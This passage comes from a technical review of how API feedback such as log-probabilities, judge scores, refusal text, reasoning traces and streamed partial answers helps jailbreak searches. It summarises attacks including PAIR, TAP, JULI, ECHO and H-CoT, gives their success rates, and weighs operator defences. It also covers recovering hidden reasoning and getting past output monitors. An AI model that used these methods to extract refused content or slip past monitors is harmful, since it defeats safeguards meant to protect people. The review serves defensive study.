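Random changes did so well partly because the researchers tested the prompt from each of 45 rounds on the target, had GPT-4o judge the replies, and kept the best round for each example. Even the search with random numbers could therefore use the text of the replies to choose the best prompt at the end. The 21 points are more useful to an operator as a result, because they estimate how much a numerical signal helps an attacker who can already read and grade the answers.

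The numbers may not carry over to jailbreaks. Many of the injected instructions were for things that models aren't specially trained to refuse, such as giving a wrong answer about a piece of code. The attack did worst on instructions meant to send the user to a fake password page, succeeding on about 20% of examples with Gemini 1.0 Pro and 10% with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The advantage also shrank when the researchers reused the finished prompts on a different Gemini model. At default settings, prompts from the search with real losses beat those from the random search by 0.5 to 11 points. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, both kinds of prompt succeeded more than 80% of the time. The model already followed nearly half of the original injections, so random changes were enough to make most attacks succeed.

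Each attack took 90 fine-tuning requests, but every request contained 1,000 candidates, so the service scored 90,000 candidates per example. Google charged nothing for the fine-tuning, and the whole set of attacks cost less than $10. The main limitation was time, at about 15 hours per example on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Labunets and colleagues reported the problem to Google in November 2024. In April 2025 Google raised the smallest training step customers could request and required batches of at least four examples. The larger step makes training change the model, and the larger batch mixes several losses. Google said attackers could "no longer correlate the reported loss values to the individual inputs". OpenAI had also raised its minimum step around January 2025. The researchers had not reported anything to OpenAI and didn't know why it made the change.

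### Why a compliant opening can lead to a useless answer

Most of these searches optimise a proxy for a successful attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues maximised the probability of a first word, and an appendix to their paper shows an answer that begins with "Sure" and then goes off topic. The model had learned that helpful answers often start this way, but a reply that does so may still not address the request.

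An attack's success rate is the chance of a compliant opening multiplied by the chance that such an opening leads to a harmful answer the attacker can use. Suppose a prompt has a 1% chance of a compliant opening, and half of those openings lead to a usable answer. The success rate is 0.5%. The search then finds a string of tokens that raises the chance of a compliant opening to 90% but disrupts the model's output so much that only 2% of those openings lead to a usable answer. The score has improved ninetyfold, but the success rate has risen only to 1.8%.

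A search makes this kind of failure more likely because it keeps any change that raises the score, including one that makes the model misread the request. A template that tells the model to start with a certain word can have the same effect, since the model can obey and still refuse in the next sentence. This may partly explain why log-probabilities did not help Nasr and colleagues, whose attacks had to make an agent carry out an action.

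Researchers can reduce the problem by scoring more of the answer. Hayase and colleagues scored the whole target sentence and counted only an exact match, so a friendly opening alone did not count as a success. Labunets and colleagues also scored the complete answer they wanted. They then tightened the benchmark's questions for the judge, which had accepted replies that mentioned the planted answer only to warn the user about it. But scoring the full answer requires the attacker to know it in advance, which is easy for a planted falsehood and much harder for someone asking for instructions they don't have.

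### Recovering a refused answer

A model can refuse and still assign high probabilities to the words of a harmful answer. Safety training often makes a refusal more likely without removing the underlying knowledge. An attacker who can choose among the model's candidate words at each step can therefore try to assemble the harmful answer.

An early attack of this type, LINT (2023), generated several continuations at certain points and used a second model to pick the most harmful one. It needed the 500 most likely tokens, far more than commercial APIs usually return. *JULI* (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025) showed that the top five can be enough.

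JULI adds a small network that adjusts the target's log-probabilities before the attacker's program picks the next word. The program adds that word to the unfinished answer and sends everything back to the API for the model to continue. The network has less than 1% as many trainable parameters as the target, and the researchers trained it on only 100 harmful questions and answers.

The knowledge comes almost entirely from the target. When the researchers used the network's output without adding the target's probabilities, the text was gibberish. In the complete attack, the network left most words unchanged and made its changes mainly at the beginnings of sentences, which often determine whether a model refuses.

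The researchers also checked how highly the models ranked each token of 100 existing harmful answers. For several models, more than 85% of the tokens were among the five most likely at their position. That figure overstates how much of an answer leaks, because ordinary words such as "the" are easy to predict in any text. Also, if each token independently had an 85% chance of being in the top five, all the tokens in a particular run of 20 would be there only 4% of the time. JULI works despite this because it can build a different answer with a similar meaning.

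Wang and colleagues tested the attack on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They had GPT-4 grade each answer from 0 to 5 on how informative and practical it was. The "forced opening" attack in the table only makes the model begin with "Sure, here's", and FLIP disguises the request.

| Target | No attack | Forced opening | FLIP | JULI with top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.06 | 1.21 | 1.38 | 3.19 |
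| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.02 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 2.21 |

The forced opening is the most useful baseline because, like JULI, it has the model continue a reply that the attacker has started, but it doesn't use log-probabilities. JULI scored about two points higher than this baseline on Gemini 2.5 Pro and less than half a point higher on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suggest that JULI does better on the Pro model because a more capable model has more knowledge to extract. Two models are too few to establish this, but if it is true, the risk from showing log-probabilities will grow as models improve.

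A score of 3.19 is also less alarming than it may look, because under the grading instructions a 3 is for answers that do what the user asked but are too simple or incomplete to be likely to cause severe harm. The paper's abstract reports a higher score for the same attack, 4.19, but that comes from a common 1-to-5 scale that gives more credit to answers that merely agree to help. When two of the researchers graded 120 answers by hand, their grades matched the stricter scale much more closely.

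### How many probabilities an API can safely show

Wang and colleagues ran JULI on Llama 3 8B with lists of different lengths to measure the effect of a cap. The scores below are on the stricter scale and cover AdvBench and a second set of requests, MaliciousInstruct.

| Log-probabilities shown per position | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| All (about 128,000) | 3.05 | 2.83 |
| Top 50 | 2.67 | 2.79 |
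| Top 10 | 2.09 | 1.23 |
| Top 5 | 2.21 | 1.67 |
| No attack | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Cutting the full list to the top five removed about a third of the attack's gain on AdvBench and nearly half on MaliciousInstruct. The researchers call this drop insignificant, but it is a real reduction. The rest of the gain remained, so a list of five is still too long to prevent recovery.

The differences between neighbouring rows are less reliable. On both sets, the attack did slightly better with five probabilities than with ten, even though the ten include those five. This is likely due to chance, since repeating the AdvBench test with five different random starting points gave scores from 2.30 to 2.82.

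The effect of a cap also depends on the attack. On AdvBench, limiting LINT to the probabilities of five tokens cut its score from 2.25 to 0.93, which would have made the cap look like a good defence in 2023. JULI scored 2.21 under the same limit. An operator who sets the cap by testing today's attacks could later face a better attack that needs fewer probabilities.

Showing no alternatives at all is a more dependable restriction. If the API returns only the token the model chose, the attacker has no other words to pick from, and this method of recovery stops working. An attacker searching for a better prompt could still use the probability of the chosen token, as in the example of the refusal that begins with "I", so an operator worried about both uses has to remove that probability too.

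An operator can also block JULI without changing the log-probabilities, by not letting customers write the start of the model's answer. JULI needs to do this because it must put its chosen word into the reply before asking for the next one. Otherwise, the API would show alternatives only for the words in the model's own refusal. This restriction does not hinder a prompt search, which needs only the first word of an ordinary reply.

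JULI also sends a separate query for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a 300-token answer takes about 300 queries. Each query includes the answer so far, which a classifier that reads prompts could detect.

Changes to the model itself can reduce how much harmful information its probabilities reveal. Wang and colleagues used JULI to attack a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. With the top five probabilities, JULI scored only 0.75 on AdvBench, compared with 0.41 for no attack. With full access to the model's weights and probabilities, it still scored 2.35. The training had not removed the harmful knowledge, but combining circuit breakers with a short list of probabilities kept JULI from extracting most of it.

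## Experiments with refusal text and judge scores

An attacker who can't see log-probabilities can still use a judge's grades as a score, and an operator can influence those grades only by changing the text the judge reads. *D-Judge* (2026) describes a defence that rewrites replies to mislead the judge. The defence cut one attack's success rate from 72.2% to 17.0% even when the attacker warned the judge about the rewriting.

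In many attacks, an attacker model also reads the reply and uses it to write the next prompt. An improvement over several rounds could therefore come from the score, the wording of the refusals, or the greater number of attempts.

### PAIR and TAP

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, one of the attacks Kaneko and Baldwin later tested. When the judge classifies a reply as not a jailbreak, the attacker model receives the reply and the verdict, then generates a suggested improvement and a new prompt. The target receives each prompt without the earlier ones. The researchers ran 30 conversations in parallel for each harmful request, with up to three attempts in each, so a search sent at most 90 queries.

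PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests on Vicuna 13B, an open model, and its successful searches took 10 queries on average. The gradient-based GCG attack succeeded on 56% on the same model, using about 256,000 queries per request. On GPT-4, PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests, with an average of 23.7 queries. These averages leave out failures, so they can be low even when PAIR rarely succeeds. On Claude Instant 1.2, it averaged 13.7 queries but succeeded on 3% of requests.

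*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) presents TAP, in which the attacker model writes four variants of each prompt. A judge discards variants that no longer match the original request, and TAP sends the rest to the target. The judge then scores the replies from 1 to 10, and TAP keeps at most the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next round. The researchers compared the two attacks on 50 requests and used GPT-4 to decide which attempts had succeeded.

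| Target | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60%, 39.6 queries | 90%, 28.8 queries |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44%, 47.1 queries | 84%, 22.5 queries |
| GPT-4o | 78%, 40.3 queries | 94%, 16.2 queries |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24%, 55.0 queries | 60%, 116.2 queries |

Much of TAP's efficiency comes from filtering out off-topic prompts before querying the target. Without this filter, the attack on GPT-4 Turbo needed 55.4 queries on average instead of 22.5, and its success rate fell from 84% to 72%. An operator can't remove this advantage by changing the target's replies, because the filter doesn't use them.

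### Graded scores and yes-or-no verdicts

Mehrotra and colleagues found no benefit from guiding TAP with a ten-point score instead of a yes-or-no verdict on GPT-4 Turbo, although the finer score should guide the search better. TAP succeeded on 86% of requests with yes-or-no verdicts and 84% with the ten-point scale, a difference of one request out of 50. It also needed nearly the same number of queries on average, 23.4 with verdicts and 22.5 with scores.

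This seems to conflict with Nasr and colleagues' argument for graded scores. TAP probably does well without them because its attacker model can judge progress from the replies. The scores also matter little early on. TAP can send at most 20 queries in its first two rounds, and it has at most ten prompts to choose from until the end of the second. Searches averaged about 22 queries, so many probably ended before the scores had eliminated any prompts.

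PAIR shows even more clearly that an attack can work without graded scores. Chao and colleagues used as the judge Llama Guard, a classifier that labels a reply safe or unsafe, and stopped each search at the first "unsafe". The attacker model therefore saw only "safe" verdicts, which gave it no way to rank its attempts. Any guidance had to come from the text of the target's replies, which PAIR would lose against a target that returns only a block or an allow.

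The score matters much more when no attacker model reads the replies. In *ECHO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a search that makes small word-level edits to the harmful request and uses only a scorer to choose among them. They ran it on Llama 2 7B Chat with four scorers and 100 requests. The table gives two independent measures of the result. StrongREJECT grades how useful a reply is for the harmful purpose, from 0 to 1, and HarmBench's classifier gives a yes or no.

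| What the scorer measured | Mean StrongREJECT score | HarmBench success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random numbers) | 0.062 | 1% |
| Words from the request that appear in the reply | 0.099 | 2% |
| Log-probability of "Sure, here is" | 0.253 | 8% |
| Harmfulness of the whole reply | 0.793 | 59% |

The researchers trained the harmfulness scorer, a small model, on nearly 30,000 replies that three larger models had graded. The log-probability scorer reached about a third of the harmfulness scorer's result on StrongREJECT and about a seventh on HarmBench. An operator who hid log-probabilities from this attack would remove only the weaker signal. The harmfulness scorer would still work, because it needs only the text.

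The comparison was somewhat unfair to the other scorers, because Wu and colleagues had tuned the mix of edits to maximise the harmfulness score. But a simpler version of the search, without the tuned mix or two other improvements, still reached 48% with the harmfulness scorer, so the tuning can't explain most of the gap between 59% and 8%.

The search also uses the scorer to choose which prompts to return at the end, so the random-number version may have found working prompts and failed to return them. Labunets and colleagues avoided this problem in their own random-number control by having a judge choose the best round. In ECHO, choosing well at the end doesn't seem to be enough. Simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes moves to a worse prompt on purpose, succeeded on 5% of requests with the harmfulness scorer, even though it kept a record of the best prompt found. With the same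 scorer and budget, a search that always built on the single best prompt reached 21%, and one that kept ten candidate prompts reached 48%. The value of a signal therefore depends heavily on how the search uses it.

The weak result for log-probabilities may not apply to other attacks either. Andriushchenko and colleagues had far more success on this model with a search that changed arbitrary tokens, which allows much more freedom than swapping words in the request.

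ECHO also needs many queries, an average of 877 per request. When the researchers sent its finished prompts to GPT-5.4 without further search, only 10% of requests succeeded, even counting the best of 25 prompts for each. The evidence that a full-text score helps attackers so much comes from small open models without separate classifiers.

### Using the feedback in advance

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, compared signals in a different kind of attack. They trained a small network to choose among 17 ways of rewriting a prompt, and GPT-4 then did the rewriting. They rewarded the network for choices that led towards a jailbreak of Qwen3 8B, an open reasoning model. The attack could make up to five attempts per request.

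| Reward during training | Success rate | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice of rewrite) | 64% | 4.53 |
| Yes or no | 82% | 3.10 |
| GPT-4's score from 0 to 10 | 88% | 2.45 |
| The model's attention to harmful words | 96% | 1.71 |

The reward in the last row uses the target's attention weights, which measure how strongly each word of the prompt and the reasoning influences the answer. Commercial APIs don't return these weights, so only the first three rows apply to an attacker who depends on an API. In those rows, random rewriting succeeded on almost two thirds of requests. Learning from a yes or no added 18 percentage points, and a graded score added another 6.

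These gains don't measure the value of feedback during an attack, because the network never receives the target's reply. It chooses a rewrite based on the current prompt, the number of attempts so far and its previous choice. The reply only determines whether the attack stops. The network learned from rewards earlier, over 6,000 training steps on 200 other requests.

An attacker can gather most of the feedback on a surrogate model. Lin and colleagues took prompts that had worked on Qwen3 8B with the attention-based reward and tried them on two commercial models. The success rate was 64.0% on OpenAI's o4-mini and 71.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hiding signals on those two services would not have affected the training.

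A surrogate can also supply a score during an attack. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B to estimate how likely a prompt is to be refused. Their attack uses this estimate to decide which failed prompts to develop further, and uses the surrogate's attention to find the parts of a prompt most likely to cause the refusal. On Gemma 7B it reached a 90% success rate with 18 queries, while the best competing attack needed 62. On Llama 3 8B it reached 88% within 25 queries, compared with 48.5% for TAP.

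Chen and colleagues explain this by showing that different models tend to refuse the same prompts, with rank correlations often close to 0.90. That figure overstates the agreement because the test set mixed harmful prompts with harmless ones. If half of the prompts were harmful, and two models agreed on which half but ranked the prompts within each half at random, their rank correlation would still be 0.75. The attack's low query counts are better evidence that a surrogate's refusal score is useful.

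### Weaker attacker models need more guidance

An attacker needs some skill to read a refusal and work out what to change, and a numerical score can partly make up for a lack of that skill. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that ranks sets of prompts by the log-probability of a compliant opening. A language model then explains why the better prompts might have done better, and the attacker model uses the explanation in the next round. The researchers tested the attack on Llama 3 8B with two attacker models, the stronger of which was Mixtral.

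| Attack | Vicuna 13B as attacker | Mixtral 8x7B as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 20% | 66% |
| TAP | 18% | 76% |
| Guided by log-probabilities | 64% | 88% |

The attack that used log-probabilities beat the better of the two text-only attacks by 44 percentage points with the weaker attacker model and by 12 points with the stronger one. When the researchers reversed the order of the ranked prompts, the explanations also reversed and the success rate fell, which confirms that the attack was using the ranking.

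The attacks did not have equal budgets, however. The attack guided by log-probabilities used 240 replies per request, plus nearly 2,000 log-probability readings to compare possible next steps. On a commercial API, each reading would count as a query. This extra searching could explain some of the attack's lead.

In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with feedback from a judge. Their judge rates how a reply handles the request and how relevant, specific and complete it is. Depending on the ratings, the attack works on the weakest aspect, changes its strategy, or restarts from the best attempt so far. The researchers compared this attack with PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, a 2025 attack that discovers strategies automatically and reuses them. All the attacks used Mixtral as the attacker model and were limited to ten queries per request.

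| Attack | Five open models (average) | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 58.8% | 39% | 22% | 2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 59.6% | 44% | 22% | 4% |
| TAP | 72.6% | 67% | 62% | 15% |
| Detailed judge feedback | 84.4% | 78% | 66% | 19% |

In attacks on Qwen2.5 7B, replacing Mixtral with the weaker Vicuna 13B lowered TAP's success rate from 76% to 32%. The success rate of the attack with detailed feedback fell only from 86% to 78%.

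The detailed feedback may not be the only cause of these results, because the attack also differs from its competitors in other ways. It runs six lines of attack in parallel, which start from different strategies. After five queries, it already led the best competitor by 12 to 14 percentage points on three of the open models. If the six lines take turns, none of them has received any feedback by then, so the early lead must come from the starting strategies and from choosing the best of the five replies. By the tenth query, each line has used feedback at most once.

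A larger query budget gives an attack more opportunities to use feedback. Going from 10 to 40 queries raised the average success rate on the open models only from 84.4% to 86.8%, but on Claude Haiku 5.5 the rate rose from 19% to 31%. TAP reached 25% on that model with 40 queries. More attempts would have produced some of this increase even without feedback, and Tan and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

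Vicuna 13B and Mixtral 8x7B date from 2023, and attackers now have access to much stronger models. If the pattern in these experiments continues, hiding log-probabilities will hinder a strong attacker model less than a weak one, because the strong model can learn more from the text that remains.

### What the wording of a refusal adds

Some refusals reveal more to an attacker than others. A target can decline in one line, explain its objection, or decline and suggest a safe alternative. It can also deflect by answering a harmless version of the question without openly refusing. An explanation could show an attacker which part of the prompt caused the refusal, and a deflection could show how the target interpreted the request.

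There is little direct evidence on how much any of this helps. The PAIR and TAP papers vary the attacker's instructions, the judge and the shape of the search, but never the target's refusals. Tan and colleagues' judge distinguishes plain refusals, refusals with an alternative, and deflections, but their attack responds to all three in much the same way, by scoring the reply near zero and changing strategy.

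A simple, direct test would be to run the same attack twice and, in one run, replace every refusal with the same short sentence before the attacker model or the judge reads it. The difference in success rates would show how much the refusals' original wording helped the attack. A third run could keep the refusals' explanations but remove their suggested alternatives.

Indirect evidence suggests that refusals helped early attacker models only modestly. Chao and colleagues found that PAIR was most likely to succeed on the first or second attempt in a conversation, and the attacker model writes its first attempt before seeing any reply. Sabbaghi and colleagues extended PAIR to 15 rounds against Llama 2 7B, but only two of its jailbreaks, or 11%, came after the third round. For their own attack, which is guided by log-probabilities, 37% of successes came after the third round.

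After a few refusals, PAIR's attacker model tended to drift away from the original request. This is understandable, because a refusal indicates what triggered it, and the easiest way to avoid another is to ask for something harmless. TAP filters out prompts that have drifted, which may explain part of its advantage over PAIR.

The success rate would fall in later rounds even if every refusal were informative, because the easiest requests succeed first and leave mostly hard ones. The log-probability result is stronger evidence, because that attack was also left with mostly hard requests and kept finding jailbreaks.

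Uniform refusals would also make the judge's scores less useful to the attacker. On TAP's scale, a plain refusal gets a 1, so if a target always refused in the same words, every attempt would tie until one drew a different reply. TAP's good results with yes-or-no verdicts suggest that ties alone would not stop the attack. The main reason to use short, uniform refusals is therefore that they give the attacker model little to read, but nobody has yet measured that benefit properly.

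### When the judge is wrong

Most of these searches stop at the first reply that the judge accepts, so one wrong acceptance can end the search with a useless answer. Chao and colleagues checked several judges against the majority vote of three human experts on 100 prompts and replies. GPT-4 wrongly accepted 16% of the failed attacks, and a check for refusal phrases accepted 23%. Llama Guard accepted only 7% but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. The researchers still chose Llama Guard, to avoid exaggerating PAIR's success.

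Even a judge's low error rate adds up over a search. If a judge accepts 7% of failed replies and its mistakes are independent, it has a 52% chance of accepting at least one of ten such replies. In practice, the risk is lower when most replies are plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, and higher when the search has adapted to produce replies that look compliant.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the effect of a lenient judge by replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo as TAP's judge, while still using GPT-4 to assess the final results. On GPT-4 Turbo, the success rate fell from 84% to 4%. The weaker judge often marked attempts as successful too early, so the average search ended after only 4.4 queries. If the researchers had relied on that judge's verdicts, the attack would have looked faster and more successful than the version with GPT-4 as judge.

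GPT-4's own grades were too high. When the researchers graded the replies by hand, without knowing which attack had produced them, TAP's average success rate over nine targets fell from 78% to 66%, and PAIR's fell from 58% to 53%. TAP's lead therefore shrank from 20 percentage points to 13, and on GPT-4 Turbo it shrank from 40 points to 18. GPT-4 had also guided both attacks, and an attack that selects prompts by a judge's scores can be expected to get especially high scores from that judge.

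Using one judge to guide the search and another to report the results reduces this problem. Wu and colleagues did this and had two people grade 200 of ECHO's replies without seeing any scores. HarmBench's classifier counted 71.0% as successful, and the two people counted 70.5% and 72.5%. A model's scores can therefore guide a search of nearly 900 queries without ending in replies that merely exploit the scorer's errors, if the scorer is good enough.

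Independent judges can still disagree, especially when few attacks succeed. In Tan and colleagues' results for Claude Haiku 5.5, HarmBench's classifier gave TAP a success rate of 15% and PAIR only 2%, but StrongREJECT gave PAIR a slightly higher average score, 0.222 against 0.207 for TAP.

An operator can also use a good judge to filter the target's answers. When Tan and colleagues filtered Qwen2.5 7B's answers with their own judge, the success rate of their attack fell from 86% to 1%. That drop was almost guaranteed, because the attack had searched for replies that this judge scored at 0.7 or more, and the filter blocked everything scored at 0.5 or more. But the filter also cut the success rates of PAIR and TAP, which had used other judges, to 3% and 4%. The researchers applied the filter only to finished attacks, so they did not test whether an attacker could adapt by searching for harmful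 replies that the filter lets through.

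## Experiments with visible reasoning and partial answers

A plain refusal shows an attacker only that an attempt failed. A reasoning trace can also show which rule the model applied and what made the request look harmful. *H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's reasoning about whether it may answer from its reasoning about how to answer. The second kind can contain the forbidden information itself.

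A visible trace can therefore guide the attacker's next attempt, or disclose the harmful content directly so that the attacker needs no further attempt. An operator who replaces detailed refusals with one fixed sentence reduces only the guidance. Hiding the trace addresses both harms, as long as it stays hidden.

### Imitating a model's reasoning

Kuo and colleagues wrote 50 requests for criminal methods, each presented as teaching material. Their attack adds text that imitates the target model's reasoning. They tested it in early 2025 on five models, with five or ten attempts per request. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

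| Target | Request alone | With imitated reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.8% | 94.6% |
| o1-pro | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| o3-mini | 8.4% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.2% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.6% | 100% |

The paper reports that refusal rates fell from 98% to below 2% in some cases. The effect is clearest on o1 and o1-pro, which had resisted almost every attempt. A competing attack that encodes the request succeeded in only 32.0% of attempts on o1, so the imitated reasoning was much more effective than an ordinary disguise. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini resisted little even without the attack. Without it, DeepSeek-R1 refused all five attempts on only two of the 50 requests, so simply repeating each request would have produced harmful answers to 96% of them.

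Kuo and colleagues advise companies not to display safety reasoning, because it shows attackers how a model interprets its rules. However, their results on o1 suggest that the model's reasoning about how to answer mattered more to the attack. When they rewrote o1's safety reasoning so that it approved the request, o1 still refused. The attack worked when they imitated o1's reasoning about how to answer, which they had collected from milder questions. OpenAI had begun to blank out the reasoning for some dangerous requests in the web version of o3-mini. The researchers welcomed this change, but it would not have hidden the reasoning for milder questions, which their attack used.

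The finished attack can succeed with a single query, so it shows that copying a trace is useful but not that seeing one speeds up a search. Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment is still the most direct evidence on searching, although it had no condition with the same reasoning hidden.

### Attacks that don't need the target's trace

Hiding a model's reasoning helps less if attackers can find a good substitute. The o3-mini API displayed no reasoning, so Kuo and colleagues reused the text they had prepared from o1's reasoning. That text succeeded slightly more often on o3-mini than on o1, although the paper's discussion describes the o3-mini result as weaker.

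Hiding the trace may still have helped. The encoding attack also did far better on o3-mini, at 75.4%, so that model was easier to attack in general. A fair test would run the same attack on the same model with the full trace, a summary and no trace. The o1 result does suggest that a summary can be enough for an attacker, because ChatGPT displayed only a condensed version of o1's reasoning.

Later work gives more reason to expect substitutes to work. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), several families of models reason in a similar style, so visible traces from one can stand in for hidden traces from another. In *BrainwashedLLM* (2026), the attacker develops false reasoning using only a small surrogate model. That reasoning also worked on much larger models, even though the attacker had received no feedback from them while developing it.

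Even when a reasoning trace is hidden, a token count can reveal its length. Length discloses no harmful content, but an attacker can use it to compare two refused attempts. The search in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) used only two signals from the target: whether it refused and how long its reasoning was.

Attackers might also try to reconstruct the reasoning trace. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026), researchers tried to copy a target model's skill in mathematics, science and coding. They trained models to write detailed synthetic traces from the target's questions and answers, with or without summaries of its reasoning. Models trained on these traces did better than models trained on answers and summaries alone. However, a plausible reconstruction might not contain a harmful detail that the target left out of its answer.

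### Harmful content in the trace

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, sent plain harmful requests to three chat services that displayed reasoning: DeepSeek Chat, Mistral's Le Chat and xAI's Grok. On all three, they found cases where the service refused but its displayed reasoning contained all the requested information. For example, when they asked Le Chat for a social media post encouraging behaviour such as drunk driving, its reasoning contained such a post, while its final answer recommended a designated driver. The paper does not estimate how common these cases are.

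In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning traces and answers from 15 models on about 41,000 prompts each. Two judge models scored both texts from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles, such as preventing physical harm. The traces had a worse average score than the answers for every model, but the largest gap, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was only 0.0278 points.

A small average gap can hide serious leaks. If a trace scores 5 on one principle and the answer scores 1, the gap for that prompt is only 0.2, because the average covers all 20 principles. Gemini's result could mean that about 14% of its prompts produced such a leak, or that every trace was about half a point worse than its answer on a single principle, with no serious leak.

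Li and colleagues also counted serious violations by three small open models on two sets of about 2,000 prompts. Unsafe answers outnumbered unsafe traces in four of the six comparisons, so these models' traces were not generally more dangerous than their answers. One version of DeepSeek-R1, for example, produced 354 unsafe traces and 360 unsafe answers.

Operators need to know how often an unsafe trace comes with a safe answer, which cannot be determined from totals alone. In the DeepSeek-R1 example, hiding the traces would have made little difference if every unsafe trace came with an unsafe answer, but would have prevented disclosure on 354 of about 2,000 prompts (roughly 18%) if none did.

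An operator could show a filtered reasoning trace, but current filters are poorly suited to this. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, tested 18 models that check text for safety. Fourteen of them were most accurate on prompts, less accurate on final answers and least accurate on traces.

Hiding the trace can fail too, because attackers can sometimes recover it. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered hidden traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. One trace contained harmful details that were missing from the visible answer. The researchers could not repeat the attack after reporting it to the companies. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) reports, based mainly on evidence from open-weight models, that attackers can also get a model to reveal its hidden reasoning in the visible answer.

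### The case for visible reasoning

Li and colleagues point out that visible reasoning lets users inspect how a model reached an answer, helps developers debug failures and gives monitoring systems something to check. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) cites both defences that make attacks less successful by checking reasoning traces for policy violations and attacks that exploit the same visibility.

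An operator can hide the full trace from customers and still keep much of the monitoring benefit by reading it. Users and outside researchers must then rely on the operator to notice and disclose misbehaviour. Hidden traces also create a privacy problem because, as Panfilov and colleagues note, users who share a saved conversation can't see or remove private data in its encrypted reasoning.

Instead of hiding reasoning traces, developers could train a model to keep harmful content out of them, but Panfilov and colleagues warn that this could make the traces less useful for monitoring, since the model might learn to leave out what a monitor needs to see. If developers avoid this training for that reason, the traces will still contain harmful material, which is an argument for restricting who can read them.

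Reasoning traces also don't always show when an answer will be unsafe. Li and colleagues found cases where harmless-looking reasoning led to an unsafe answer, so a monitor has to check both.

### Answers that stop partway

Many services stream answers, displaying the text while the model is still writing it. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) describes a safeguard in which a small classifier checks the unfinished answer at a few points, and the system stops the stream if the classifier flags it. The user may already have seen some harmful text by then. Kuo and colleagues saw a worse version of this problem in DeepSeek's service, which often displayed a harmful answer and then retracted it.

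The point where a classifier stops an answer can also guide an attacker's search. If the classifier stops one answer after 20 words and another after 200, the attacker has a reason to build on the prompt that produced the longer answer, even though the classifier blocked both.

*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor that ends an answer once it detects a set number of harmful tokens. Raising the limit above one means the monitor interrupts fewer harmless answers by mistake, but it also lets the attacker see more harmful text.

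*SentGuard* (2026) presents a monitor that checks an answer sentence by sentence. It saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe response, depending on the benchmark, compared with checking the complete response. These figures measure saved computation better than safety. Stopping early shows users less text only if the service would otherwise display the answer before checking it. A service that withholds each answer until it has checked the whole text shows nothing from the answers it blocks.

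Averages are also a poor measure of the worst cases, which matter because an attacker who can send many queries may need the monitor to miss only one unsafe response. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses a more informative test, which sorts a monitor's results on 813 unsafe responses into timely stops, late stops and complete misses.

A service could check each sentence before displaying it. This would add a short delay and could block any sentence that is harmful on its own, but the service might still display the early parts of an answer that becomes harmful only as a whole.

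### Safe answers that add up

Separate answers can also add up to something harmful. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, studied attackers who split a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones and combine the answers. They measure what the attacker gains as

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

where p₀ is the probability the attacker gives to the correct answer beforehand and p₁ is the probability afterwards. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

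Suppose an assistant is keeping the venue of a surprise party secret. The guest of honour knows it is one of ten equally likely restaurants, so p₀ is 0.1. The assistant won't name the restaurant but will answer practical questions about it. Five of the ten have a garden. Two open on Mondays, and only one of those two has a garden.

| What the guest learns | Probability of the right restaurant | Leakage |
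|---|---|---|
| It has a garden | 0.2 | 0.2 bits |
| It opens on Mondays | 0.5 | 1.2 bits |
| Both | 1 | 3.3 bits |

Together, the two answers leak more than twice the sum of what each leaks alone. A filter that checks each answer separately would underestimate what the guest can work out.

Multiplying by p₁ gives little weight to gains that barely improve the attacker's knowledge. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 leaks about 2.9 bits, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 leaks about 0.03 bits, although both are ninefold. Unlike the mutual information in Kaneko and Baldwin's formula, the measure counts only confidence in forbidden answers. An attacker who becomes sure of a harmless wrong answer has gained information, but none that the operator needs to protect.

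Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea on multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. A safety classifier checked every prompt and reply. A small attacker model either split each question into harmless-looking parts or used an adapted version of PAIR to try to get a direct answer. The table gives the average leakage.

| Attacker model and method | Biology | Chemistry |
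|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, split questions | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B, PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 |
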